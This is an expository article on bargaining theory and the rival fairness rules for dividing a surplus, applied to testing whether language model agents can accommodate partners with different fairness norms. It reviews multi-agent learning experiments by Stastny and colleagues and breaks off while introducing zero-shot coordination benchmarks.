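# Testing whether a language model agent can reach agreement with partners who hold different fairness rules

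## Bargaining and the rival rules for dividing a surplus

A bargaining problem arises when two parties would both gain from any of several agreements but each prefers a different one. House sales, wage talks and trade treaties are examples. Since 1950, economists and game theorists have worked out several rules that single out one agreement as fair or reasonable. These rules often conflict, so two negotiators can fail to reach a deal even when each follows a respectable rule. The same can happen to language model agents, AI systems that read and write text and can negotiate on someone's behalf, if their makers or users have given them different ideas of a fair deal. A developer can check for this by having an agent bargain with partners who hold different rules.

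### What the parties stand to gain or lose

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates the problem with a house sale. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. The £20,000 gap is the surplus, the total the two gain by agreeing compared with having no deal. Any price inside the gap leaves both better off, but every extra pound on the price goes from Mohan to Aruna, so they may settle only after a long and expensive delay, or never. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement even though some agreement would have benefited both sides. Muthoo points to trade wars, strikes and divorces as evidence that negotiators do fail in these ways.

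The formal version, from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), replaces the house and the price with payoffs, numbers that represent how much each party values an outcome. In the notation of *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), a survey of the field, a problem consists of the set $S$ of payoff pairs that the parties could reach by agreeing and the disagreement point $d$, the payoffs they receive if they reach no agreement. Both parties must consent to any agreement in $S$, but either can bring about $d$ alone by refusing.

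An agreement is Pareto-optimal when no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. In the house sale, every price between the two limits is Pareto-optimal. A sale at the same price after months of lawyers' fees is not, because both parties would have preferred to sign earlier. Pareto-optimality excludes waste, but it gives no reason to choose £52,000 over £68,000. The parties need a fairness rule for that, meaning a principle for choosing one division of a surplus as the right one.

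Nash mainly wanted to work out what two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill should expect to get, rather than what would be fair. Kıbrıs distinguishes this predictive reading of a bargaining rule from a normative one, in which the rule prescribes an outcome much as an arbitrator would. The normative reading matters here because it is the one a negotiator adopts when insisting on a rule because it is fair.

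### The rules and their formulas

The simplest rule is to split the good itself equally, so that each party gets the same number of tokens, acres or pounds, whatever these are worth to it. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, describes two friends who can share 100 dollars. If people in their community think luck should benefit everyone equally, an offer of half will probably succeed.

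Most of the other rules work on payoffs. Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for what the two parties get from an agreement, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ for what they get without one. The egalitarian rule, which Kıbrıs traces to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible:

$$\max\ \min(x_A - d_A,\ x_B - d_B)$$

When the parties can divide the good finely, this usually gives them equal gains, and "equal payoffs" is a fair name for it. When goods are indivisible, the formula above and a rule of equal payoffs can lead to different allocations. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example with three such goods, worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to another. If the first person gets the third good and the second person gets the first, each receives 35, but the second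 good is unused. If the first person instead gets the first good and the second person gets the other two, they receive 45 and 65, which is better for both. The formula ranks this allocation higher, and few people would insist on the equal one.

The utilitarian rule picks the largest total:

$$\max\ (x_A + x_B)$$

The rule does not depend on the disagreement point $d$, so it can give a party less than it would get by refusing. Kıbrıs notes that one can fix this by considering only agreements that leave nobody worse off than at $d$.

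The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains:

$$\max\ (x_A - d_A)(x_B - d_B)$$

The Nash solution selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Because the product is zero if either side gains nothing, the rule never leaves one side without a gain, but it also favours agreements with a larger total gain. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* treats the rule as a compromise between the two principles, though one closer to the utilitarian.

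The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule starts from each party's best case. Let $a_A$ be the most that A could get from any agreement that leaves B no worse off than disagreement, and define $a_B$ in the same way. The rule picks the best agreement at which both parties achieve the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

$$\frac{x_A - d_A}{a_A - d_A} = \frac{x_B - d_B}{a_B - d_B}$$

Division by contribution needs a different kind of information: who produced what. If A put in $c_A$ and B put in $c_B$, A's share of the good is

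$$s_A = \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

Need-based division gives more to the party who lacks more. It has no standard formula, because someone must first decide what counts as a need and how to measure it. Hosseini and Khanna cite studies in which recipients' merit and needs both influence how people allocate things. They also say that no single axiom of fairness is universally accepted.

### One hundred tokens

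A small game shows how much these rules can differ. Two agents, A and B, must divide 100 tokens. Each token is worth 2 points to A and 1 point to B, and the agents cannot transfer points to each other. A produced 70 tokens and B produced 30. If they fail to agree, both get zero points.

Let $t$ be the number of tokens that A receives. A's payoff is then $2t$ and B's is $100 - t$. Every split that uses all the tokens is Pareto-optimal, so efficiency alone does not determine $t$. Equal payoffs require $2t = 100 - t$, which gives A 33.3 tokens. The total payoff is $100 + t$, which is largest when A receives all the tokens. The Nash product $2t(100 - t)$ is largest at $t = 50$. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum payoffs, which are 200 for A and 100 for B, so $t$ is again 50.

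| Rule | A's tokens | A's points | B's points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs (egalitarian) | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 133.3 |
| Equal tokens | 50 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Nash | 50 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Contribution | 70 | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Utilitarian | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Whether two fairness rules conflict depends on which player holds which rule. Suppose that A believes in dividing by contribution and B believes in equal payoffs. A claims 70 of the 100 tokens and B claims 66.7, for a total of 136.7. If neither concedes, both score zero, although any split that gives each of them some tokens would have been better for both. If the beliefs are swapped, A claims only 33.3 tokens and B claims only 30, so both claims can be met with more than a third of the tokens left over.

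In the utilitarian row, B gets exactly what it would get without an agreement, so a self-interested B has no reason to accept. A utilitarian playing B would hand over every token, and a utilitarian playing A would demand them all.

Three of the rules give 50 tokens, so an observer who sees an agent hold out for 50 cannot tell which of the three it follows. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) classifies bargaining rules by whether they treat payoffs as comparable between people. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, the payoff numbers have no concrete meaning, and doubling one side's scale does not change the division. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules treat A's points as comparable with B's. If each token were worth 4 points to A instead of 2, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would still give A 50 tokens, while equal payoffs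 would cut A's share to 20. Anyone who uses the game therefore has to specify whether a point means the same for both agents, because otherwise the demand for equal payoffs makes little sense.

Small changes to the game make the three rules give different answers. If A receives 40 points when the talks fail and B still gets nothing, the equal-tokens rule still gives A 50 tokens, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give A 60. Those two rules differ if both sides get nothing when the talks fail and B has no use for more than 60 tokens. The Nash rule still gives A 50, because the even split remains available and the limit removes only divisions that the rule did not select. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B's best case drops from 100 points to 60, and A's share rises to 62.5 tokens.

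### Can theory settle which rule is right?

Each rule is the only one that satisfies a particular list of conditions, so choosing between the rules means choosing between the conditions. Nash proved that only his rule satisfies four conditions together: Pareto-optimality, symmetry, independence from the scale of each party's payoffs, and the condition that removing options nobody chose leaves the choice unchanged. As Kıbrıs recounts, Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the last condition and replaced it with a requirement that a party should not lose when its own opportunities grow and the other side's best case stays the same. Only their rule satisfies the new list. The egalitarian rule is the only one left if we drop independence from scale, relax Pareto-optimality slightly, and require that a larger set of options never hurt anyone.

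Another attempt has the parties bargain over the rules. Kıbrıs describes a game by the economist Eric van Damme in which each player declares a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, the set of possible agreements shrinks so that neither player can get more than their declared rule gave them, and the players apply their rules again to what remains. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing theirs alone) has both players declaring the Nash rule. This result holds for players who choose their rules strategically and have already accepted this procedure for resolving conflicts, so it doesn't help a negotiator whose partner sincerely believes that the person who produced 70 tokens should keep 70.

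The contribution rule does not fit Nash's framework, which treats two negotiations with the same $S$ and the same $d$ as the same problem, whatever their history. Kıbrıs reports that critics have objected to this. The payoffs do not show who produced the tokens, so A and B may disagree about which facts are relevant before they disagree about any formula.

### Why symmetric games hide the disagreement

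*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), a paper on separately trained learning agents, uses the term normative disagreement for a conflict of this kind, in which the parties follow different but defensible fairness rules. The word "defensible" excludes simple greed. Suppose two parties must choose between agreements with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second party does slightly better under the second agreement, but that agreement has a smaller total, a poorer worst-off party and more inequality. No impartial rule, meaning one whose verdict stays the same when the parties trade places, would prefer it. A party who holds out for 11 is therefore being greedy, not defending a different principle.

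A two-player game is symmetric if, for every payoff pair $(a, b)$ that the players can reach, they can also reach $(b, a)$. Stastny and colleagues illustrate the contrast between symmetric and asymmetric games with Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. In the symmetric version, the payoffs are (3, 2) if both attend Bach, (2, 3) if both attend Stravinsky, and (0, 0) if they go to different concerts. Choosing the concert by a fair coin toss gives each person an average payoff of 2.5 and is consistent with every impartial rule.

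In their asymmetric version, Bach gives the two players payoffs of (4, 1) and Stravinsky gives (2, 2). Reasonable people could now recommend three different outcomes, depending on which rule they use. The utilitarian rule favours Bach, with a total of 5 against 4. The egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky, where the worse-off person gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash rule favours the coin toss, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5 against 4 under either concert.

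The same happens with the tokens if each is worth 1 point to both agents and each agent produces 50. Nearly every rule in the table then gives each agent 50. The utilitarian rule is a partial exception, since all complete splits have the same total and it selects 50 only if the midpoint is adopted as a tie-breaker. An agent that had learned only to offer half would reach agreement with every partner in this game, so its success would not show how it handles a partner with other principles. Equal payoffs per token are not enough to make the rules agree, however. If A produced 70 of the tokens, an agent that divides by contribution would give A 70, while agents following the other rules would give A 50.

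The test therefore uses asymmetric problems such as the 100-token game. An evaluator prepares a fixed set of partners, each with its own fairness rule, and has the tested language model agent bargain with each of them. This setup comes from zero-shot coordination benchmarks, which pair an agent with partners it has never met. The evaluator counts how many talks end in impasse, adds up the value that the two sides failed to collect, and checks whose rule the final split resembles. If the tested agent plays A and asks for 70 tokens, it can agree at once with a partner who believes in dividing by contribution. A partner who wants equal payoffs claims 66.7 tokens but would get only 30 under the same request, so the two reach a deal only if at least one of them gives way.

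## What norm accommodation is, and the first experiments on it

Norm accommodation means recognising that a partner follows a different fairness rule and adjusting to reach an agreement that benefits both sides. In the 100-token game, suppose player A divides by contribution and so claims 70 tokens, while player B believes in equal payoffs and so claims 66.7. If A works out the rule behind B's demand and settles for fewer than 70 tokens, A has accommodated that rule. A does not have to adopt B's rule outright. A deal that gives A 50 tokens also counts, because both players score more than the zero points they would get from an impasse.

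The definition of norm accommodation covers both what the agent understands and what it does. The final split shows only what the agent did, and several cruder habits can produce the same split.

### Habits that resemble accommodation

An agent that always yields drops its own claim as soon as the partner states one. Against B, it reaches agreement and ends with 33.3 tokens. But if B opened at 66.7 and would have settled for 50, the yielding agent gave up 16.7 tokens it could have kept. An accommodating agent can state its own rule, ask about the partner's, and concede only when the partner turns out to be firm.

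Always splitting the difference takes even less understanding. If A proposes to keep 70 tokens and B proposes that A get 33.3, the midpoint gives A 51.7. This works with partners who are willing to compromise, but ends in impasse with a partner who will accept only the split its own rule picks. It also rewards exaggeration. If B opens by demanding 95 tokens for itself, A's share at the midpoint falls from 51.7 to 37.5, even though B has given no better reason for its claim.

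An agent that has no fairness rule and just tries to collect as many points as it can is harder to distinguish from an accommodating one. If B insists on equal payoffs, the agent without a rule takes 33.3 tokens because 66.7 points are better than none, and an accommodating agent would accept the same deal. An evaluator can tell them apart only by also using a pliable partner. Against a B who accepts anything, the agent without a rule takes nearly all the tokens, whereas an agent that believes in division by contribution asks for its 70.

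### Three hard cases

Consider an agent that accepts every offer. Its talks never fail, so on a count of impasses it is perfect. To find out whether it recognises fairness rules, the evaluator can add a partner whose demand no fairness rule supports. Suppose B demands 80 tokens and leaves A 20, for payoffs of 40 to A and 80 to B. An impartial rule has to rank this outcome level with its mirror image, 80 for A and 40 for B. But a split with 40 tokens for A gives A 80 points and B 60, which is better for B and costs A nothing. Any impartial rule that also respects Pareto-optimality therefore ranks that split above B's demand. The same argument excludes every demand by B for more than 66.7 tokens, which is exactly what equal payoffs would give B. (It covers only rules that look at payoffs. A B who could point to greater need might still have a case.)

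Both partners want more than A would like to give, but only the one who asks for 66.7 tokens has a principle behind the figure; the other asks for 80 without one. An accommodating agent may eventually take 20 tokens rather than nothing, but it should resist the demand for 80 more strongly than the demand for 66.7. If it accepts both immediately, it has not distinguished the principled demand from the other.

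Suppose an agent accommodates only the rules that favour it. It plays A and starts from equal payoffs, so it claims 33.3 tokens. A contribution partner offers it 70 and a utilitarian partner offers it 100, and it accepts both offers. This is no evidence of accommodation, because the claims did not overlap in either pairing and nobody had to give way. To an observer, though, it could look as if the agent had adopted two foreign rules. When a partner's rule would give it less than its own rule does, the same agent holds out and the talks collapse, so it does not meet the definition of accommodation in the cases where an adjustment is necessary.

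We can therefore learn something from a deal only if the parties' claims overlap. It also helps to have the tested agent play both seats. Arguing for contribution as A gets the agent 70 tokens instead of 33.3, and arguing for equal payoffs as B gets it 66.7 instead of 30. An agent that does both is most likely choosing whichever principle gives it more tokens.

The last hard case is an agent that treats a sincere rule as defection, meaning a breach of cooperation for private gain, and punishes it. A offers B 30 tokens, B asks for 66.7 in good faith, and A concludes that B is cheating and retaliates. Defending its own rule would be sensible against the B who demands 80, but A cannot tell that B from the sincere one. Stastny and colleagues hold that an agent should treat normative disagreement differently from defection, but one of the algorithms they tested did not.

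### Norms and norm-adaptive policies

In their 2021 paper, Stastny and colleagues give accommodation a formal counterpart. Let $h$ be a history, everything a player has observed so far, and let $\mathcal{H}_i$ be the set of all histories that player $i$ could face. A policy $\pi_i$ is a complete plan that fixes what player $i$ does after each history, possibly with some randomness. A norm is then a list of six items, three for each player:

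$$N = \left(\Pi_i^N,\ p_i,\ \Pi_i^p\right)_{i=1,2}$$

Here $\Pi_i^N$ contains the policies with which player $i$ complies with the norm. The function $p_i$ reads a history and returns True if the player should respond to a deviation and False otherwise. The set $\Pi_i^p$ contains the policies for punishing deviations. A policy is compatible with the norm if it complies as long as $p_i$ returns False and punishes when $p_i$ returns True:

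$$\pi_i(h) = \begin{cases} \pi_i^N(h) & \text{if } p_i(h) = \text{False} \\ \pi_i^p(h) & \text{if } p_i(h) = \text{True} \end{cases}$$

In this sense, a norm includes a fairness rule, what counts as a breach, and what happens after one. The punishment can be mild. In the repeated concert game Bach or Stravinsky, one norm is that both players always choose Bach, and if one deviates, the other responds by choosing Bach again. Another norm is the same but with Stravinsky. If one player follows the Bach norm and the other follows the Stravinsky norm, they will go to different concerts in every round.

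For a norm-adaptive policy, take a set $\mathcal{N}$ of at least two norms and a function $N_i$ that assigns one of them to every history, with each norm assigned to at least one history. A policy $\pi_i'$ is norm-adaptive if, after every history, it acts as some policy compatible with the assigned norm would act:

$$\text{for every } h \text{ there is a } \pi_i \text{ compatible with } N_i(h) \text{ such that } \pi_i'(h) = \pi_i(h)$$

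Being norm-adaptive is a weaker condition than norm accommodation. It means being able to act on more than one norm, while accommodation also requires that the partner's rule prompts the agent to change norms and that the change makes a deal possible. A player who chooses Bach for ten rounds and Stravinsky from then on, whatever the partner does, is norm-adaptive, because the definition allows $N_i$ to depend only on the number of rounds. The agent that adopts only rules in its own favour can also be norm-adaptive. The agent that accepts every offer is not, provided that no norm in $\mathcal{N}$ allows a demand for 80 tokens.

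The paper also allows for higher-order norms, such as "when our rules conflict, toss a coin between them." A policy that complies with a higher-order norm is itself norm-adaptive. Such a norm can settle a dispute only between players who share it, and players may disagree about the odds of the coin as easily as about the tokens.

### The games

Stastny and colleagues presented their experiments at two workshops of the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They used two asymmetric bargaining games. One is a repeated version of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, in which both players choose a concert simultaneously in every round. The payoffs are (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. Neither player can gain by causing a mismatch, so neither is tempted to cheat. The researchers regard the game as a minimal example of bargaining failure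 caused purely by normative disagreement.

In the other game, the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, players do face a temptation to be greedy. A red player and a blue player move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, but only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. The total reward is largest if both players always go for the Cooperation coin, but one of them gains more from this than the other. A rule that takes inequality into account therefore lets the player who gains less sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation. An observer would see the same move whether that player was following such a rule or being greedy.

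For comparison, the researchers used two games with a single obvious way to cooperate. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The other was the original Coin Game, in which each player has a colour. A player earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

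### The learning algorithms

The players were small reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Some were tables with one entry for every possible pair of moves in the previous round, and others were neural networks with a few dozen units per layer. None was a language model, and none could talk. Each agent had access to the other's exact rewards, which the algorithms required.

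One algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit fairness rule. Each learner takes into account that its own behaviour shapes what the other learns. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the numbers that determine the two players' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the total rewards they can expect, with later rewards counting for a little less. Player 1's update is

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

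The term with $\delta$ alone represents ordinary learning, a small step in the direction that raises player 1's own reward. The last term estimates how a change in player 1's behaviour would alter the direction of player 2's learning, and how much player 1 would gain from that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding this last term is enough for both players to learn to cooperate.

The other algorithm, amTFT(w), does take a fairness rule as an input. Its name is short for approximate Markov tit-for-tat with welfare function $w$, where a welfare function is a fairness rule written as a formula. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises $w$ and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. During play, it compares the reward from the partner's actual move with the reward the cooperative move would have brought. If the partner appears to be gaining by departing from the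 cooperative policy, the agent switches to the punishment policy for a while.

The experiments used two such rules. One was the utilitarian rule. The other, an inequity-averse rule, subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total:

$$w^{\text{IA}} = V_1 + V_2 - \beta \cdot \mathbb{E}\,|e_1 - e_2|$$

The quantities $e_1$ and $e_2$ are running sums of each player's rewards in which older rewards count for less, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The egalitarian rule, by contrast, depends only on the smaller gain. If we ignore the running sums and apply the penalty to a single round, Bach scores $5 - 3\beta$ and Stravinsky scores 4, so Stravinsky scores higher once $\beta$ exceeds one third.

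Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge in their March 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, that they chose these two rules largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them directly. Demir, Aydın and colleagues criticise the inequity-averse rule in *Fairness over Equality*, arguing that methods which push raw rewards towards equality struggle in asymmetric dilemmas and can encourage defection.

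### What happened when the rules differed

The researchers compared self-play, in which an agent meets the partner it trained with, with cross-play, in which it meets an agent from a separate training run. They split cross-play into pairs with the same rule and pairs with different rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents usually kept cooperating in cross-play. In the two bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same rule and sharply when their rules differed.

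In the draft's Bach or Stravinsky experiment, LOLA agents from 40 training runs averaged (2.69, 1.34) with their training partners and (1.30, 0.70) with partners they had not trained with, which is half the total payoff. Successful runs had settled on always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them. These are the best outcomes under the utilitarian, inequity-averse and Nash rules respectively, although the agents had not been given any of these rules. When an agent from a Bach run met one from a Stravinsky run, each kept playing what it had learned. The averages also show that some runs went wrong even between training partners. Outcomes that waste nothing, and any average of them, lie on the line between (4, 1) and (2, 2). On that line, 2.69 for player 1 leaves about 1.65 for player 2, who actually averaged 1.34.

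For amTFT(w) the contrast was starker. The averages again come from 40 training runs.

| Pairing in Bach or Stravinsky | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, same training run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both inequity-averse, same training run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both utilitarian, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

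The scores were zero whichever player held which rule. If player 1 is inequity-averse and player 2 is utilitarian, each insists on the concert that is better for the other, and both get nothing. Player 1 insists on Stravinsky, although Bach would give it 4 points, and player 2 insists on Bach, although it would get 1 point there instead of 2.

The agents did not punish each other in this game. According to Stastny and colleagues, amTFT(w) did not classify the partner's different choice as defection and had no other way to respond to it. The likely reason is that a player who causes a mismatch gains nothing by it, so the algorithm has no profit to detect. But in the asymmetric Coin Game, a player who takes a Disagreement coin does profit. There, amTFT(w) punished some moves as defection even though they followed an impartial rule.

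Some of the researchers' choices limit what these comparisons can show. In Bach or Stravinsky, training with the utilitarian rule sometimes produced agents that chose Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded them. Leaving them out makes separately trained utilitarians appear to agree more reliably than they did. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian behaviour, and the researchers labelled the runs that came slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". The two rules were therefore so similar that the mismatch did little extra damage. The clearest evidence for the effect of conflicting rules comes from amTFT(w).

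### A score that depends on the list of rules

Payoffs in different games are not comparable, so the paper converts them to a common scale. Choosing one fairness rule as the yardstick would take sides in the very disagreement under study. The researchers instead scored an outcome by whichever rule in a set $\mathcal{W}$ rates it highest. Let $\pi$ be the pair of policies in play and $\pi^d$ the pair that represents failure to cooperate, and write $G_w(\pi) = w(\pi) - w(\pi^d)$ for the improvement over failure under rule $w$. The score is then

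$$\text{NormalizedScore}(\pi) = \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \frac{G_w(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} G_w(\pi')}$$

The denominator is the largest improvement that any pair of policies $\pi'$ could bring under rule $w$, so each fraction is the share of that improvement the players achieved. An outcome scores 1 if it is the best possible under at least one rule in the set.

How good this measure is depends a lot on how it treats compromise. For example, in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, where failure gives both players 0, the players could toss a fair coin to choose between the two concerts.

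| Outcome | Average payoffs | Utilitarian fraction | Egalitarian fraction | Nash fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | (4, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Always Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Fair coin | (3, 1.5) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules in $\mathcal{W}$, both concerts score 1 and the coin scores 0.9. Two players therefore score lower when they meet halfway than when one gets its way, although the coin wastes nothing. Adding the Nash rule to $\mathcal{W}$ raises the coin's score to 1 without any change in the players' behaviour.

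The same effect is stronger in the 100-token game. When the set contains the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, giving A all the tokens scores 1, and so does equalizing payoffs. An even split of the tokens scores 0.75, because it achieves 150 of a possible 200 points in total and 50 of a possible 66.7 for the worse-off agent. No complete division between those two extremes scores lower, even though the equal-tokens, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all recommend the even split. Giving A 70 tokens scores 0.85, even if two agents who both divide by contribution agree on it at once. The contribution rule cannot be added to the set in its usual form, because the formula uses only payoffs.

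The score also depends on when payoffs are averaged. It applies to expected payoffs, so the coin toss gets 0.9. If an evaluator instead scored each game and then averaged the scores, the coin toss would get 1, because every game would end in one of the two concerts. Players who alternate concerts within one long game would still get 0.9, although their average payoffs are the same as with the coin toss.

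A score of 1 also doesn't show who gave way or how little a party received. In the token game, the utilitarian outcome scores 1 even though B gets exactly what it would have received in an impasse. The measure separates cooperation from breakdown in the researchers' own games, which is what they needed it to do. An evaluator who wants to credit compromise has to add compromise rules to the set or use a different measure.

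### Changing the rule before punishing

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues built amTFT(W), which takes a set $\mathcal{W}$ of fairness rules instead of a single rule. The agent starts with one rule from its set, picked at random or by preference. If it detects that the partner is following a different rule, it draws a new rule from the set. If it detects defection, it punishes as before. The agent checks for a different rule before it checks for defection, so a sincere disagreement no longer triggers punishment, which addresses the third hard case above.

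In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. The size of the sets affects how quickly agents find a common rule. Suppose that both agents redraw at the same time after each mismatch, with every rule in their sets equally likely. If the sets contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ rules and share $m$ of them, the chance of a match on any draw is $m/(n_1 n_2)$. Two agents with the same two rules match with probability 1/2, so they need two draws on average. Two agents with the same ten rules need ten. For large sets, the researchers suggest giving more weight to the rules that the partner probably follows. The agent then needs some idea of the partner's rule before it starts guessing.

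The paper reports the normalized scores of separately trained agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. In the table below, the rows appear to be player 1 and the columns player 2. The paper uses that order elsewhere but does not state it for this table.

| Player 1's set of rules | Player 2: utilitarian | Player 2: inequity-averse | Player 2: both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
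| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both rules | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian player 1 with an inequity-averse player 2 scores 0.12, close to total breakdown. If they exchange rules, they score 0.92, higher than two utilitarians achieve together. The paper does not comment on this gap, but its description of the game suggests an explanation. Cooperation coins benefit one player more than the other. If player 2 gains less, an inequity-averse player 2 will sometimes take a Disagreement coin to even things out, and a utilitarian player 1 will see an unearned profit and retaliate by blocking the coins. After the exchange, the utilitarian player 2 never takes the Disagreement coin, and the inequity-averse player 1 would have allowed it anyway. Player 1 therefore has nothing to punish, and the two keep collecting Cooperation coins. This explanation is an inference that could be checked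 against a record of which player punished which moves.

If this is right, the Coin Game behaves like the 100-token case, where whether two rules clash also depends on which player holds which rule. An evaluator who tested each pair of rules in only one arrangement could report either near-total failure or near-total success, depending on the arrangement. The two scores average 0.52, which is far from either result.

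In the same table, letting a utilitarian player 1 use both rules raises the score against an inequity-averse player 2 from 0.12 to 0.91. When player 2 is the flexible one and player 1 remains utilitarian, the score rises only to 0.69. This fits the same explanation, since a flexible player 1 no longer mistakes fairness for theft, whereas a flexible player 2 is punished until it happens to draw the utilitarian rule. The other pairings had little room to improve. Giving both rules to an inequity-averse player 1 even lowers the score slightly in every column, from 0.92 to 0.85 at worst, though the table has no error bars, so the drops may be noise. The benefit the paper reports for the Coin Game still comes almost entirely from pairing a utilitarian player 1 with an inequity-averse player 2.

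The earlier draft tried a version with communication. Before playing Bach or Stravinsky, each agent announces the set of rules it is willing to follow. If the sets overlap, the agents draw a rule at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each falls back on a default policy. If both agents announce both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse rule, their average payoffs are (3, 1.5). If player 1 announces both rules but player 2 announces only the inequity-averse one, they follow that rule and receive (2, 2), so the less flexible player gets the rule it wants. The later paper analyses this weakness, as well as a limit on what agents with conflicting rules can earn from each other. Stastny and colleagues note in the draft that agents could dispute even the random draw, since each would prefer odds that favour its own rule.

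### From these agents to a language model

Both versions of the remedy follow a fixed procedure through a list that the programmer wrote, so they cannot accommodate a partner whose rule is not on it. The paper calls for methods that learn more of this, and suggests agents that could discuss which principles to use. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) takes a step towards learning with Welfare Function Search, which treats the choice of a welfare function against an unknown opponent as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a player tries options with unknown payoffs and gradually favours those that do well. The 2024 paper reports more desirable outcomes in self-play without a loss against simpler learning opponents. However, an agent that chooses a rule by its returns is not quite recognising its partner's rule, and it may look much like the agent with no fairness rule of its own.

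The assumption of known payoffs is the bigger obstacle to applying the results to language model agents. Stastny and colleagues gave both players the same correct model of the game, including each other's rewards, but they note that people often have reasons to hide or misstate what they want. In the 100-token game, B's demand for 66.7 tokens equalises the payoffs only if a token is worth 2 points to A and 1 to B. If A does not know these values, it cannot tell from the demand alone whether B is being fair or greedy. The agents also held the same beliefs about how the game worked, so the study did not cover disputes in which the parties accept the same rule but disagree about the facts it applies to. Unlike these agents, a language model agent can ask its partner about its payoffs and beliefs, but it then has to decide whether to believe the answers.

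## What zero-shot coordination benchmarks contribute, and where the analogy fails

In the bargaining experiments of Stastny and colleagues, agents that did well with their training partner often failed with an agent from another training run. The same problem occurs in purely cooperative games, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure it. They call the goal zero-shot coordination, which means working successfully with a partner the agent has never practiced with. A bargaining test can copy much of how these benchmarks choose partners and score results, but the benchmarks use games in which both players want the same outcome, while bargainers want different ones.

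### A private code in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which all players are on one team and each sees everyone's cards except their own. The team plays cards in rank order to complete five stacks, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25 (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). A player can use a turn to give a hint that identifies all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand.

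Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself or partners that learn alongside it. One agent learned to hint the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from a separate run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Either code works when both players use it. Agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 in cross-play with agents from separate runs.

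Self-play gives an agent no reason to avoid codes that an outsider couldn't understand, because a code that both copies share raises the score either way. A high self-play score therefore partly reflects the partner's existing knowledge of the code.

Self-play has a much better record in competitive games like chess and Go than in cooperative ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show that an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that planned for perfect play, while a partner's mistakes can hurt an agent that relied on them. In the competitive game, the agent expects the opponent to play perfectly and plans for a reward of 3, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to help it reach a reward of 8, but both get 1 when the partner makes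 a mistake.

### Levers and kitchens

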